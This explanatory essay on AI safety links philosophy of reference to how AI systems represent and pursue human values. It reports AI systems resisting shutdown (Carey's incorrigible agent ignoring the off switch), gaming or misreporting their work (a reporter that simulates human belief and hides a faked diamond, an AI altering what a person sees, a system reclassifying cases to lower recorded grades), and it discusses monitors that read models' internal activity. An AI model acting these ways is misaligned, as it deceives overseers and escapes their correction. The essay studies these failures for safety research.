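In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued that English speakers in 1750 used "water" for the same stuff that chemists now call H₂O, although none of them knew its composition. He imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. Someone from 1750 who called that liquid "water" would have been wrong, even if no test at the time could have shown it. Putnam thought that speakers fix the reference of such a word with samples, so "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the local samples, and chemists can find out later what makes it the same.

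The stones from which Stuart Armstrong's robot learned to collect diamonds all sparkled, were carbon crystals and came from mines. On this view, if the programmers used "diamond" as Putnam's speakers used "water", the word refers to any stone with the same inner structure as those samples, which includes laboratory-grown diamonds but not cubic zirconia.

The answer is less definite if the samples are of two kinds. Putnam mentions jade, a name that covers two minerals with different compositions. The answer also depends on what the people who introduced the name intended it to mean. If doctors had introduced "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to mean "whatever disease most of these patients have", it might have referred to hepatitis C all along. But they defined it by exclusion, so Cimino was right to forbid the renaming.

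Hartry Field described a harder case in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists believed that momentum is mass times velocity, and that a body's mass is the same for every observer. Relativity has two quantities that could be "mass", and each fits only one of these beliefs. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the body's momentum. That takes relativistic mass, which grows with speed and so differs between observers. For example, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, and its momentum is 1.25 kg times its velocity.

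Field concluded that no fact settles whether Newton meant relativistic mass or rest mass by "mass", and that the word partially denoted each. A Newtonian statement is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree.

On Putnam's view, when editors later split a term, we should look for the successor that fits the old samples. On Field's view, we should check each old statement against every successor and keep the statements that are true under all of them. The robot's training diamonds still count as diamonds on Field's view, because they qualify in all three senses, but the goal as stated doesn't settle whether a laboratory-grown one counts.

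Some split terms are unlike "mass", though. For example, old statements about limbs stayed true after editors split "limb". The Gene Ontology's "ribosomal chaperone activity", which had mixed up a class of gene products with a process, is closer to Field's case. Field's rule seems safer for an agent because it identifies the cases that need a human decision. Putnam's rule settles more cases, but only if people meant to refer to a hidden nature that their samples share.

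### Values that concern hidden things

People often care about things they have never observed. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that learns what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One of the worlds contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. She ranks it about the same as a similar world without one, although she would much prefer the second.

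In her own model of the world, her values depend on hidden variables, Z, which she has to infer from what she sees, X. The difference is between

what she values: u(Z)

what her rankings reveal: the average of u(Z), given X and her beliefs

An AI that maximises the second quantity can succeed by changing what she sees. *The pointers problem distilled* warns that such an AI would treat suffering as acceptable as long as nobody could see it. More pictures would help only until the AI found something they didn't show.

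The AI therefore has to find her hidden variables in its own model, and they may not be there. She may want her grandmother's ghost to be at peace, but nothing in an accurate model corresponds to the ghost. "Happiness" might correspond to several brain processes that usually occur together. She may never have worked out what she thinks about many of her own variables, so she couldn't always answer if the AI asked her. De Blanc's map between whole models doesn't solve this, because it could match the two models well overall and still mistranslate the one variable she cares about.

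### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes the AI's model contains the relevant fact, but it is hard to get the AI to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People then choose the sequence whose video looks best. If a sequence would let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the video would look fine, but the predictor would probably need to represent the theft to forecast the video correctly.

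The builders could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the fact in the predictor's model and puts it in human terms, but they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
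|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the camera with a crude drawing | The drawing | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only cases they understand, such as the first three. Both reporters answer those correctly, so training does not favour the translator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, training will favour the simulator, because it will match all 10,000 labels and the translator will match only 9,900.

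Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would separate the two kinds of reporter. Someone could operate the vault, deceive the people watching, and then label the case truthfully. This data would rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that draws every conclusion available from human knowledge. AI assistants could help people learn more science before they label anything. But the predictor might learn things through training much more easily than people could learn them through science, and a thief could then exploit something that only the predictor had learned.

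The remaining option was for people to adopt whatever model predicts the videos best and use it to label the cases. The problem with this option is called ontology mismatch. The best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then people who adopted it could predict the video but still not know whether the diamond was there.

An AI's model might not match human concepts because it is about atoms, or because it describes societies without representing individuals. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy models that people wouldn't recognise as using abstractions. They suggest that the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but they couldn't describe how people would recognise it in every possible model.

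They also considered penalising complicated reporters, because a simulator must contain a whole model of human beliefs, while a translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the simulator needs a million numbers and the translator needs ten for each unit in the predictor, the translator is simpler when the predictor has 50,000 units but twice as complicated when it has 200,000. They were more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computation, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

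All this concerns clear questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The researchers set aside borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 should count.

### What became of the problem

Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 for significant progress within a year. The problem was still open in 2026, when *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues) clarified one limit by proving two results about agents trained on feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided training doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another.

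Their example is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. These give different answers only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. This resembles the non-identifiability of ontology-wired networks, where different internal weights give the same predictions.

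The theorem rules out certainty, but a method could still work most of the time. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal activity. However, the theorem assumes that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, so it describes the easier case in which every human concept has a counterpart. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

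*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluation of varying quality, telling the model how good each evaluation is, and then asking it during deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model has to extrapolate beyond the evaluators it was trained with, and may produce what a slightly more careful person would believe instead of the truth. The method could still be an improvement if it catches more mistakes than ordinary training does.

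### Natural latents

Some concepts must have a counterpart in another model, under conditions that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state precisely. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
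- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Alice draws a coin from a bag with equal numbers of two kinds, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. She tosses it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. She can be almost certain of the kind from either day's results, because she will get about 600 heads or about 900. Once she knows the kind, Monday's results don't help her predict Tuesday's. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

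Bob has no concept of kinds of coin and instead thinks about where a lead weight sits inside each one. If the weight's position fully explains why Monday's and Tuesday's results are similar, it must also determine the kind. Otherwise, someone who knew the position could still learn the kind from Monday's tosses and use it to predict Tuesday's better, so the position wouldn't fully explain the similarity.

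The translation theorem generalizes this. It assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, make the same predictions about them, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "only if" holds because Bob could use Monday's results as his latent. They satisfy mediation trivially, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from Monday's results alone, and by the same argument from Tuesday's. If she tossed the coin only once a day, one day's result wouldn't be enough to recover it, because a single toss would reduce her uncertainty about the kind of coin only from one bit to 0.91 bits on average.

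Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. If a latent Λ satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε₁ bits, and another latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy with an error of at most ε₂ bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly and leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

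The winning side is not itself a natural latent, because if the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" leaves that out. The winning side can still be recovered from the bias because it is redundant, and a redundant concept can be found in someone else's model as long as that person's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same two parts, each can work out the other's, so their words for these latents are effectively synonyms.

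Temperature is a good example that doesn't involve coins. Any reasonably large portion of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature as the rest, and distant portions are otherwise nearly independent. Newtonian mass also looks like a safe concept at everyday speeds. For an airliner, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, so a physicist can use either one as Newton's "mass". At 60% of the speed of light, Newton's predictions fail, which violates the theorem's assumption that the two models predict the same things.

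### Concepts that may not carry over

The most serious objection is that many things people value may fail the conditions. Redundancy requires a concept to leave traces in at least two parts of the world. A genocide might well pass, even if it is missing from someone's pictures, because it leaves graves, gaps in records and missing relatives. One person's secret grief may leave almost no trace outside her mind. There may be nothing else in the vault to show that a perfect fake diamond isn't real. Wentworth and Lorell accept that some distributions have no natural latent. We don't know how many human values have one, and they don't try to measure this in their paper.

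A small average error can also hide large errors in the cases that matter. In Carol's example, most of the uncertainty comes from the 6% or so of coins whose chance of heads is within about three percentage points of 50%. An ordinary user would rarely encounter these coins. But if an agent had to make coins that count as "mostly heads", and heavily weighted coins cost more, it would make coins whose chance of heads was as close to 50% as it could. The diamond maximiser would look for borderline cases in the same way.

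Also, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is the complete record of Monday's tosses, translating it means counting the heads, which Alice could have done without him. If an AI's latent is the position of every atom in a room, the function that picks out "diamond" may be as long as the dictionary that made Christiano and colleagues' complexity penalty fail. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

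The assumption of equal predictions is also a problem. People want to question the vault's AI because it can predict things they can't. The theorem can still apply to parts of the world that people and the AI predict equally well, but those are the parts where people need the AI's help least.

Wentworth and Lorell have evidence that different minds often form the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if they had to choose among all possible meanings. Researchers also find features in neural networks that resemble human concepts, and can successfully merge some separately trained networks. Many common concepts will therefore probably have counterparts in an AI's model, but the evidence is weaker for the unusual or borderline concepts that a powerful agent's goal might depend on.

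### New words for machine concepts

If a machine's concept has no human counterpart, people could learn it and name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words for such concepts, and for human concepts that they want machines to learn. One of their examples is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and nobody has identified the general idea behind it. In chess, by contrast, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

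In their own demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word with a list of numbers, so they trained lists for the new words and left the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words stood for human ideas about the length and diversity of responses, and users could put them in ordinary instructions. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good response. People could study that standard by using the word in a request and reading what the model wrote.

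A new name also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept matches the human one. Researchers found a unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of reviews and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give its concept a separate name, such as sentiment-M, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered. Naming a residual feature in a bottleneck model requires the same caution.

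They consider the objection that machines' concepts will converge on human ones as models grow. They reply that this may have seemed true while machines were catching up with people, but that the concepts of superhuman systems will probably move further from human ones. The idea of natural latents suggests that both sides could be partly right, since larger models may keep sharing with people the concepts that many parts of the world reflect, while also developing others that people lack.

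Another objection is that a long description in existing words could replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may be possible, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good reason to coin a word once people understand the concept. Before then, as Hewitt and colleagues recognise, a word lets people refer to the concept but doesn't explain it.

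### Turning internal activity into text

A model can also be trained to describe internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method using two additional copies of a language model. The first turns the original model's activations into a written explanation. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that explanation alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding.

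Unlike with the reporter in the vault, nobody labels the explanations, so training doesn't directly reward the first copy for writing what people already believe. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training doesn't directly reward true or readable explanations either. The two copies could in principle develop a code that only they can read, much as a leaky bottleneck model stores information about swelling in the decimals of other concepts' values. In practice, the explanations became more informative during training in all three models tested.

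The explanations have revealed things the models didn't write. On a set of programming problems used to measure ability, they indicated that Anthropic's model Claude had recognised a test in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked automated investigators to find it without seeing the training data. Most attempts still failed with the explanations, but 12% to 15% succeeded, compared with less than 3% without them.

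Some explanations are also wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text given to the model. Anyone can check that kind of claim against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each set of activations.

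If a machine concept has no human name, the first copy may describe it with the nearest familiar word, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that the word didn't quite fit. A poor reconstruction could show that something was missing, but not what it was.

Even so, Anthropic now relies more on this kind of translation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but as of December 2026 the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

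## How should a model act while its concept scheme is in doubt?

Repairing a concept scheme takes time. After the histone split, curators had to sort the old annotations by hand. A model trained on the old terms may have to keep answering questions during such a review. The model's builders have six main options, some of which can be combined.

| Option | Fault it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
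| Go on under the old scheme | A split that makes no difference to the task | Answers stop matching newer data |
| Translate and go on | A renamed or duplicate term with one clear successor | A wrong translation looks like any other answer |
| Answer only where both schemes agree | A split with known successors | No answer in the cases that prompted the split |
| Lower the model's confidence | Cases that nobody has sorted yet, or a suspected gap | Somebody has to estimate by how much |
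| Defer to a person | A fault that affects few cases, or dangerous ones | Delay, and the person may share the mistake |
| Revise the scheme | A missing concept, or a term that covers two things | The new categories may not be what people meant |

### The histone split under each option

A drug company may need to block the proteins that read a methyl tag but not those that erase it. A model trained on the old term "methylated histone binding" gives a new protein a 90% chance of having that function.

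That prediction may well be right under the old scheme. It is good enough for a biologist who only wants to know which proteins bind methylated histones, but it would mislead the company. Some users may not know there is a problem. An undated database entry, *methylated histone residue binding*, still marks the term as not obsolete.

A program that translated the prediction would probably turn it into "histone reader activity". GONUTS's *Category:GO:0035064 ! obsolete methylated histone binding*, a wiki copy of the term's entry, suggests only this successor, though its comment also allows narrower terms under it. The translation is right for reader proteins but would label every eraser as a reader. It also fails for negative records, because a protein that doesn't bind methylated histones may still be a reader. The definition in FlyBase's *CV Term Report* (2026) includes proteins that recognise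 other modifications or an unmodified histone.

If the model answers only where the two schemes agree, it can report that the protein probably contacts a histone. It can't recommend blocking the protein, because that recommendation depends on the distinction the old scheme lacks. This approach applies Hartry Field's rule for "mass" to a prediction. It is safe here, but it doesn't help the company much.

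Lowering the model's confidence requires a rough estimate of how many of the proteins are readers and how many are erasers. Suppose curators re-examine a sample of old records and find that 70% are readers and 30% are erasers. The model's 90% confidence then splits into a 63% chance that the new protein is a reader and a 27% chance that it is an eraser. If the company values blocking a reader at 1 and blocking an eraser at −3, the average result is 0.63 − 0.81 = −0.18, so it should leave the protein alone. Someone who saw only that the chance of success had fallen from 90% to 63% might still go ahead, so the company also needs to know that most of the remaining 37% is the chance of a harmful outcome.

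The company could instead pay a curator 0.1 to find out which kind of protein it is. If she is always right, the average result is 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.53. If she mistakes each kind for the other with probability e, the average is 0.53 − 1.44e, so asking her is better than giving up on the protein if e is below about 0.37. Before the split, though, she might only have confirmed that the protein bound methylated histones.

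Revising the scheme would help with this protein and every later one. The builders would need enough sorted records to train the model on the new terms, and until they had those records, they would have to use one of the other options.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

Builders need to know that the scheme is in doubt before they can choose among these options. Comparing accuracy or looking for contradictions can reveal a fault in a dataset, but a robot in someone's kitchen has to detect a fault while it works. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, building on earlier work on predicting how pedestrians move.

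Robots that learn from people usually treat a person's input as evidence about which of several goals she has. If none of the goals is right, the robot adopts a wrong one anyway. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates how well each goal explains what she did, using the formula

P(u | θ, β) = e^(−β × C(u, θ)) / Σ e^(−β × C(u′, θ)), summed over all the inputs u′ she could have given

Here u is her input, such as a path she guides the robot's arm along, and θ is a possible goal, stored as weights on features such as the distance from a laptop. C(u, θ) is the cost of that path under that goal. β measures how closely her behaviour fits the goal, and at β = 0 every path is equally likely. The robot starts with a probability for each combination of θ and β, multiplies it by P(u | θ, β), and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

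Suppose she chooses among three paths with costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some goal. If β is 3, the formula gives the lowest-cost path a probability of 95% and the highest-cost path 0.2%. If β is 0, each path has a probability of 33%. So choosing the lowest-cost path is evidence for a high β, while choosing the highest-cost path is strong evidence for a low one. If her path has a high cost under every goal the robot can represent, the most likely β is low for all of them, and the robot can flag this.

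Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot's confidence was low for every goal.

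The method failed when a known feature happened to fit. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. The robot could also be unsure when no feature was missing. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured dropping it to table height at once. A single gradual demonstration therefore looked like noise to the robot, although all 12 together pointed to the right goal.

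For pushes during a task, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared effort of her push, ‖u*‖² is that of the gentlest one, k is the number of joints she can push (seven for this arm), and λ is a constant. With λ = 1 and ‖u*‖² = 1, a push with a squared effort of 1.5 gives a β of 7, and one with a squared effort of 8 gives 0.5. A lot of apparently wasted effort suggests that she was trying to change something else. The robot then updates its goal by

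new θ = old θ − α × w × (change in the features)

where α sets the speed of learning and w is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. If a push lowers the cup by 2 units and α is 0.1, the weight against height rises by 0.18 when w is 0.9, but by only 0.02 when w is 0.1.

Bobu and colleagues estimated how β relates to w from the pushes of 12 more people, then tested the method with another 12 participants on four tasks. The robot had the feature that needed correcting in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. When the feature was missing, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always learned at full strength (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing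 the task or understanding what they wanted. That fits the method, which limits the damage from a missing feature but doesn't supply the feature.

MixCEM, the 2025 bottleneck design, uses less unlabelled information when a concept prediction is uncertain, so its uncertainty changes its answer, while the robot's changes only what it learns. Both methods can fail when a wrong category fits a case well enough to produce high confidence. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with richer sets of goals, where some goal will explain almost any single input. Only a large and varied set of inputs would then expose the fault.

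They suggest that a robot with low confidence can stop and ask, give more weight to the parts of the task it is surest of, or discard the correction and carry on. The last option seems risky. If someone pushes the robot's arm away from a child, and the robot has no feature for children, it should learn little about laptops from the push, but it should still move away.

### When a robot does better by obeying

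*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should follow orders it can't explain. In the paper's model, a person who knows her own goals orders an action at each step, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates would serve her better. If the robot's picture of her possible goals is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

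The result changes if the robot lacks a feature that the person giving it orders cares about. Suppose it scores three paths on speed and distance from a laptop as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the robot gives these features, one of the outer paths is at least as good as the middle one. If she orders the middle path because the other two pass close to a child, the robot will treat the order as a mistake, since no goal it can represent makes that path the single best choice.

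Milli and colleagues simulated robots with missing or extra features in a setting with ten actions and ten features that mattered. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, because they had more ways to make sense of an order, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This makes a robot safer but makes missing features harder to detect, since the robot can use the extra ones to explain an order that was really about something else.

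They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks for each whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other order. If the robot has the right features and picks the goal that makes the order most probable, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it finds too often that it would have disobeyed, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

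### An agent that ignores the off switch

The test can fail completely if two actions share one category. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent watching a person who repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one. The agent's scheme treats both as the same action, so it predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test. But when it acts for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the agent could ignore shutdown instructions forever.

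The same could happen with the histone terms. Suppose an agent records each of a chemist's choices as "blocks methylated histone binding". Even if she only ever blocked readers, the agent would predict her choices perfectly and then go on to block erasers.

Carey also shows how an error in the agent's goal can make it ignore a shutdown order. In his game, a safe action is worth 1, shutting down is worth 0, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. The faulty agent therefore always prefers the risky action, even when ordered to shut down. In 5% of games, it takes the risky action when the true value is −50. The person loses an average of 2.5 per game this way, which is more than they can gain from the other games.

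If the agent has to obey the shutdown order, the person can do better by ordering the safe action and shutting the agent down if it disobeys. This earns a payoff of 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the others, or 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the agent finds a route around the point where the button works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't help, because an agent with the correct goal then shuts itself down too. Making the agent indifferent to shutdown works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off.

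The game shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is, and Carey chose the numbers to make the loss large. But the problem is fairly general. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier shutdown results to agents that maximise expected reward in any finite environment they can only partly observe. In its setting, an agent that shuts down earns 0 forever, while its faulty reward is positive even in states that people consider catastrophic, so it has no reason to choose shutdown in those states.

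An agent can also learn to respect shutdown if its model is good enough. *Human Control* (2023) proves this under four conditions: the agent can work out the relevant hidden facts from what it observes, it can make shutdown happen, the person never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better, and the agent knows what the person has seen. A faulty concept scheme could break the first and last conditions, because the agent can't tell two facts apart if its concepts treat them as the same.

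Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the agent even if the agent's goals and categories are wrong. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. This seems right for an order to stop, but obedience is less useful when an order contains the faulty category. If the company tells a system to block methylated histone binding, a perfectly obedient system will also block erasers.

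### Should a model revise its own categories?

An agent that can't change its categories will keep making the mistakes they cause until someone else notices. The agent may be the first to have enough data to see that a category covers two things. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with very low confidence in all its goals could switch to a richer set, though this would take more data and computation. Waiting for a person to propose every change would be slow, and people may not know which concept is missing.

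An agent that can change its categories may drift away from what people meant by them. Suppose each revision replaces 2% of the original cases that a term still covers. Each step looks harmless, but after 50 revisions only 36% of the original cases remain. A revision can also make the agent's work look better than it is. A system that has to keep osteoarthritis grades low could reclassify the worst cases as another disease, which would lower the recorded grades without helping any patient.

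Mistakes in a goal are harder to correct than mistakes in a prediction, so it seems reasonable to give an agent more freedom to revise categories it uses only for prediction than those in its goal, and no freedom to revise what counts as an order to stop. In practice, the two uses are hard to separate because one term can serve both, as when biologists predicted "methylated histone binding" and the drug company targeted it.

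The ways in which people already correct ontologies suggest some conditions for letting a model revise its own scheme:

- **A record of the change.** Cimino wanted editors to describe what they had changed and why. For a model, the record should also allow comparison with the original scheme, since comparing only neighbouring versions would miss slow drift.
- **Reversibility.** Gene Ontology editors can restore an obsolete term, and users can go back to a dated release. But restoring a model's old categories doesn't undo what it did under the new ones.
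- **Human approval.** Experts review every change that an AI agent proposes to the Cell Ontology. This protects against drift only if the reviewers can recognise a subtly wrong definition, which not all curators can.

Together, these conditions would let a model propose a revision and test it on a copy of the scheme while the old version stayed in use. The resulting delay matters little for a catalogue of genes but could matter a lot for a robot about to hit something.

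### OpenAI's guidance for unforeseen cases

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is itself a set of written categories, and OpenAI knows it can't foresee every case. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October 2026 revision partly by the need for good judgment, within human intent and oversight, in situations that instructions "don't explicitly address".

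*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new text that warns against following instructions only literally, because a model is most needed "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". The text also warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should raise considerations the person may have missed, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. The same approach applies to instructions from OpenAI, including those in the Spec.

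In one example from the Spec, a user who once asked not to be allowed to order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), the Spec counts both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The earlier instruction relied on the category "on impulse", and only the user can say whether this order belongs in it. By the same reasoning, a system that had to block methylated histone binding should tell the company that the term has been split into separate categories and ask which proteins the company meant.

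The Spec is stricter about oversight. A new principle requires models to cooperate with legitimate correction, replacement and shutdown, even when they are confident they are right. No instruction in a conversation can override it. Models may object through legitimate channels but must not hide relevant information. 日本時事新聞 points out that an earlier version already instructed models not to aim to escape shutdown, but had no separate principle of cooperation.

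Only OpenAI can revise the Spec. It has published eight versions since May 2024, with a public log of changes. The log shows, for example, that the latest version lets users override a rule about side effects that they couldn't override before. The revisions therefore have a record and human approval, though the people who approve them work for the company that makes the models.

The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its models don't yet fully behave that way. Mowshowitz welcomes the principle on oversight but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The lava cake example is fairly easy because the user can answer and nothing bad happens while the model waits. It is less helpful to a model that discovers a faulty category halfway through a long task, when nobody is available and stopping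 has drawbacks.
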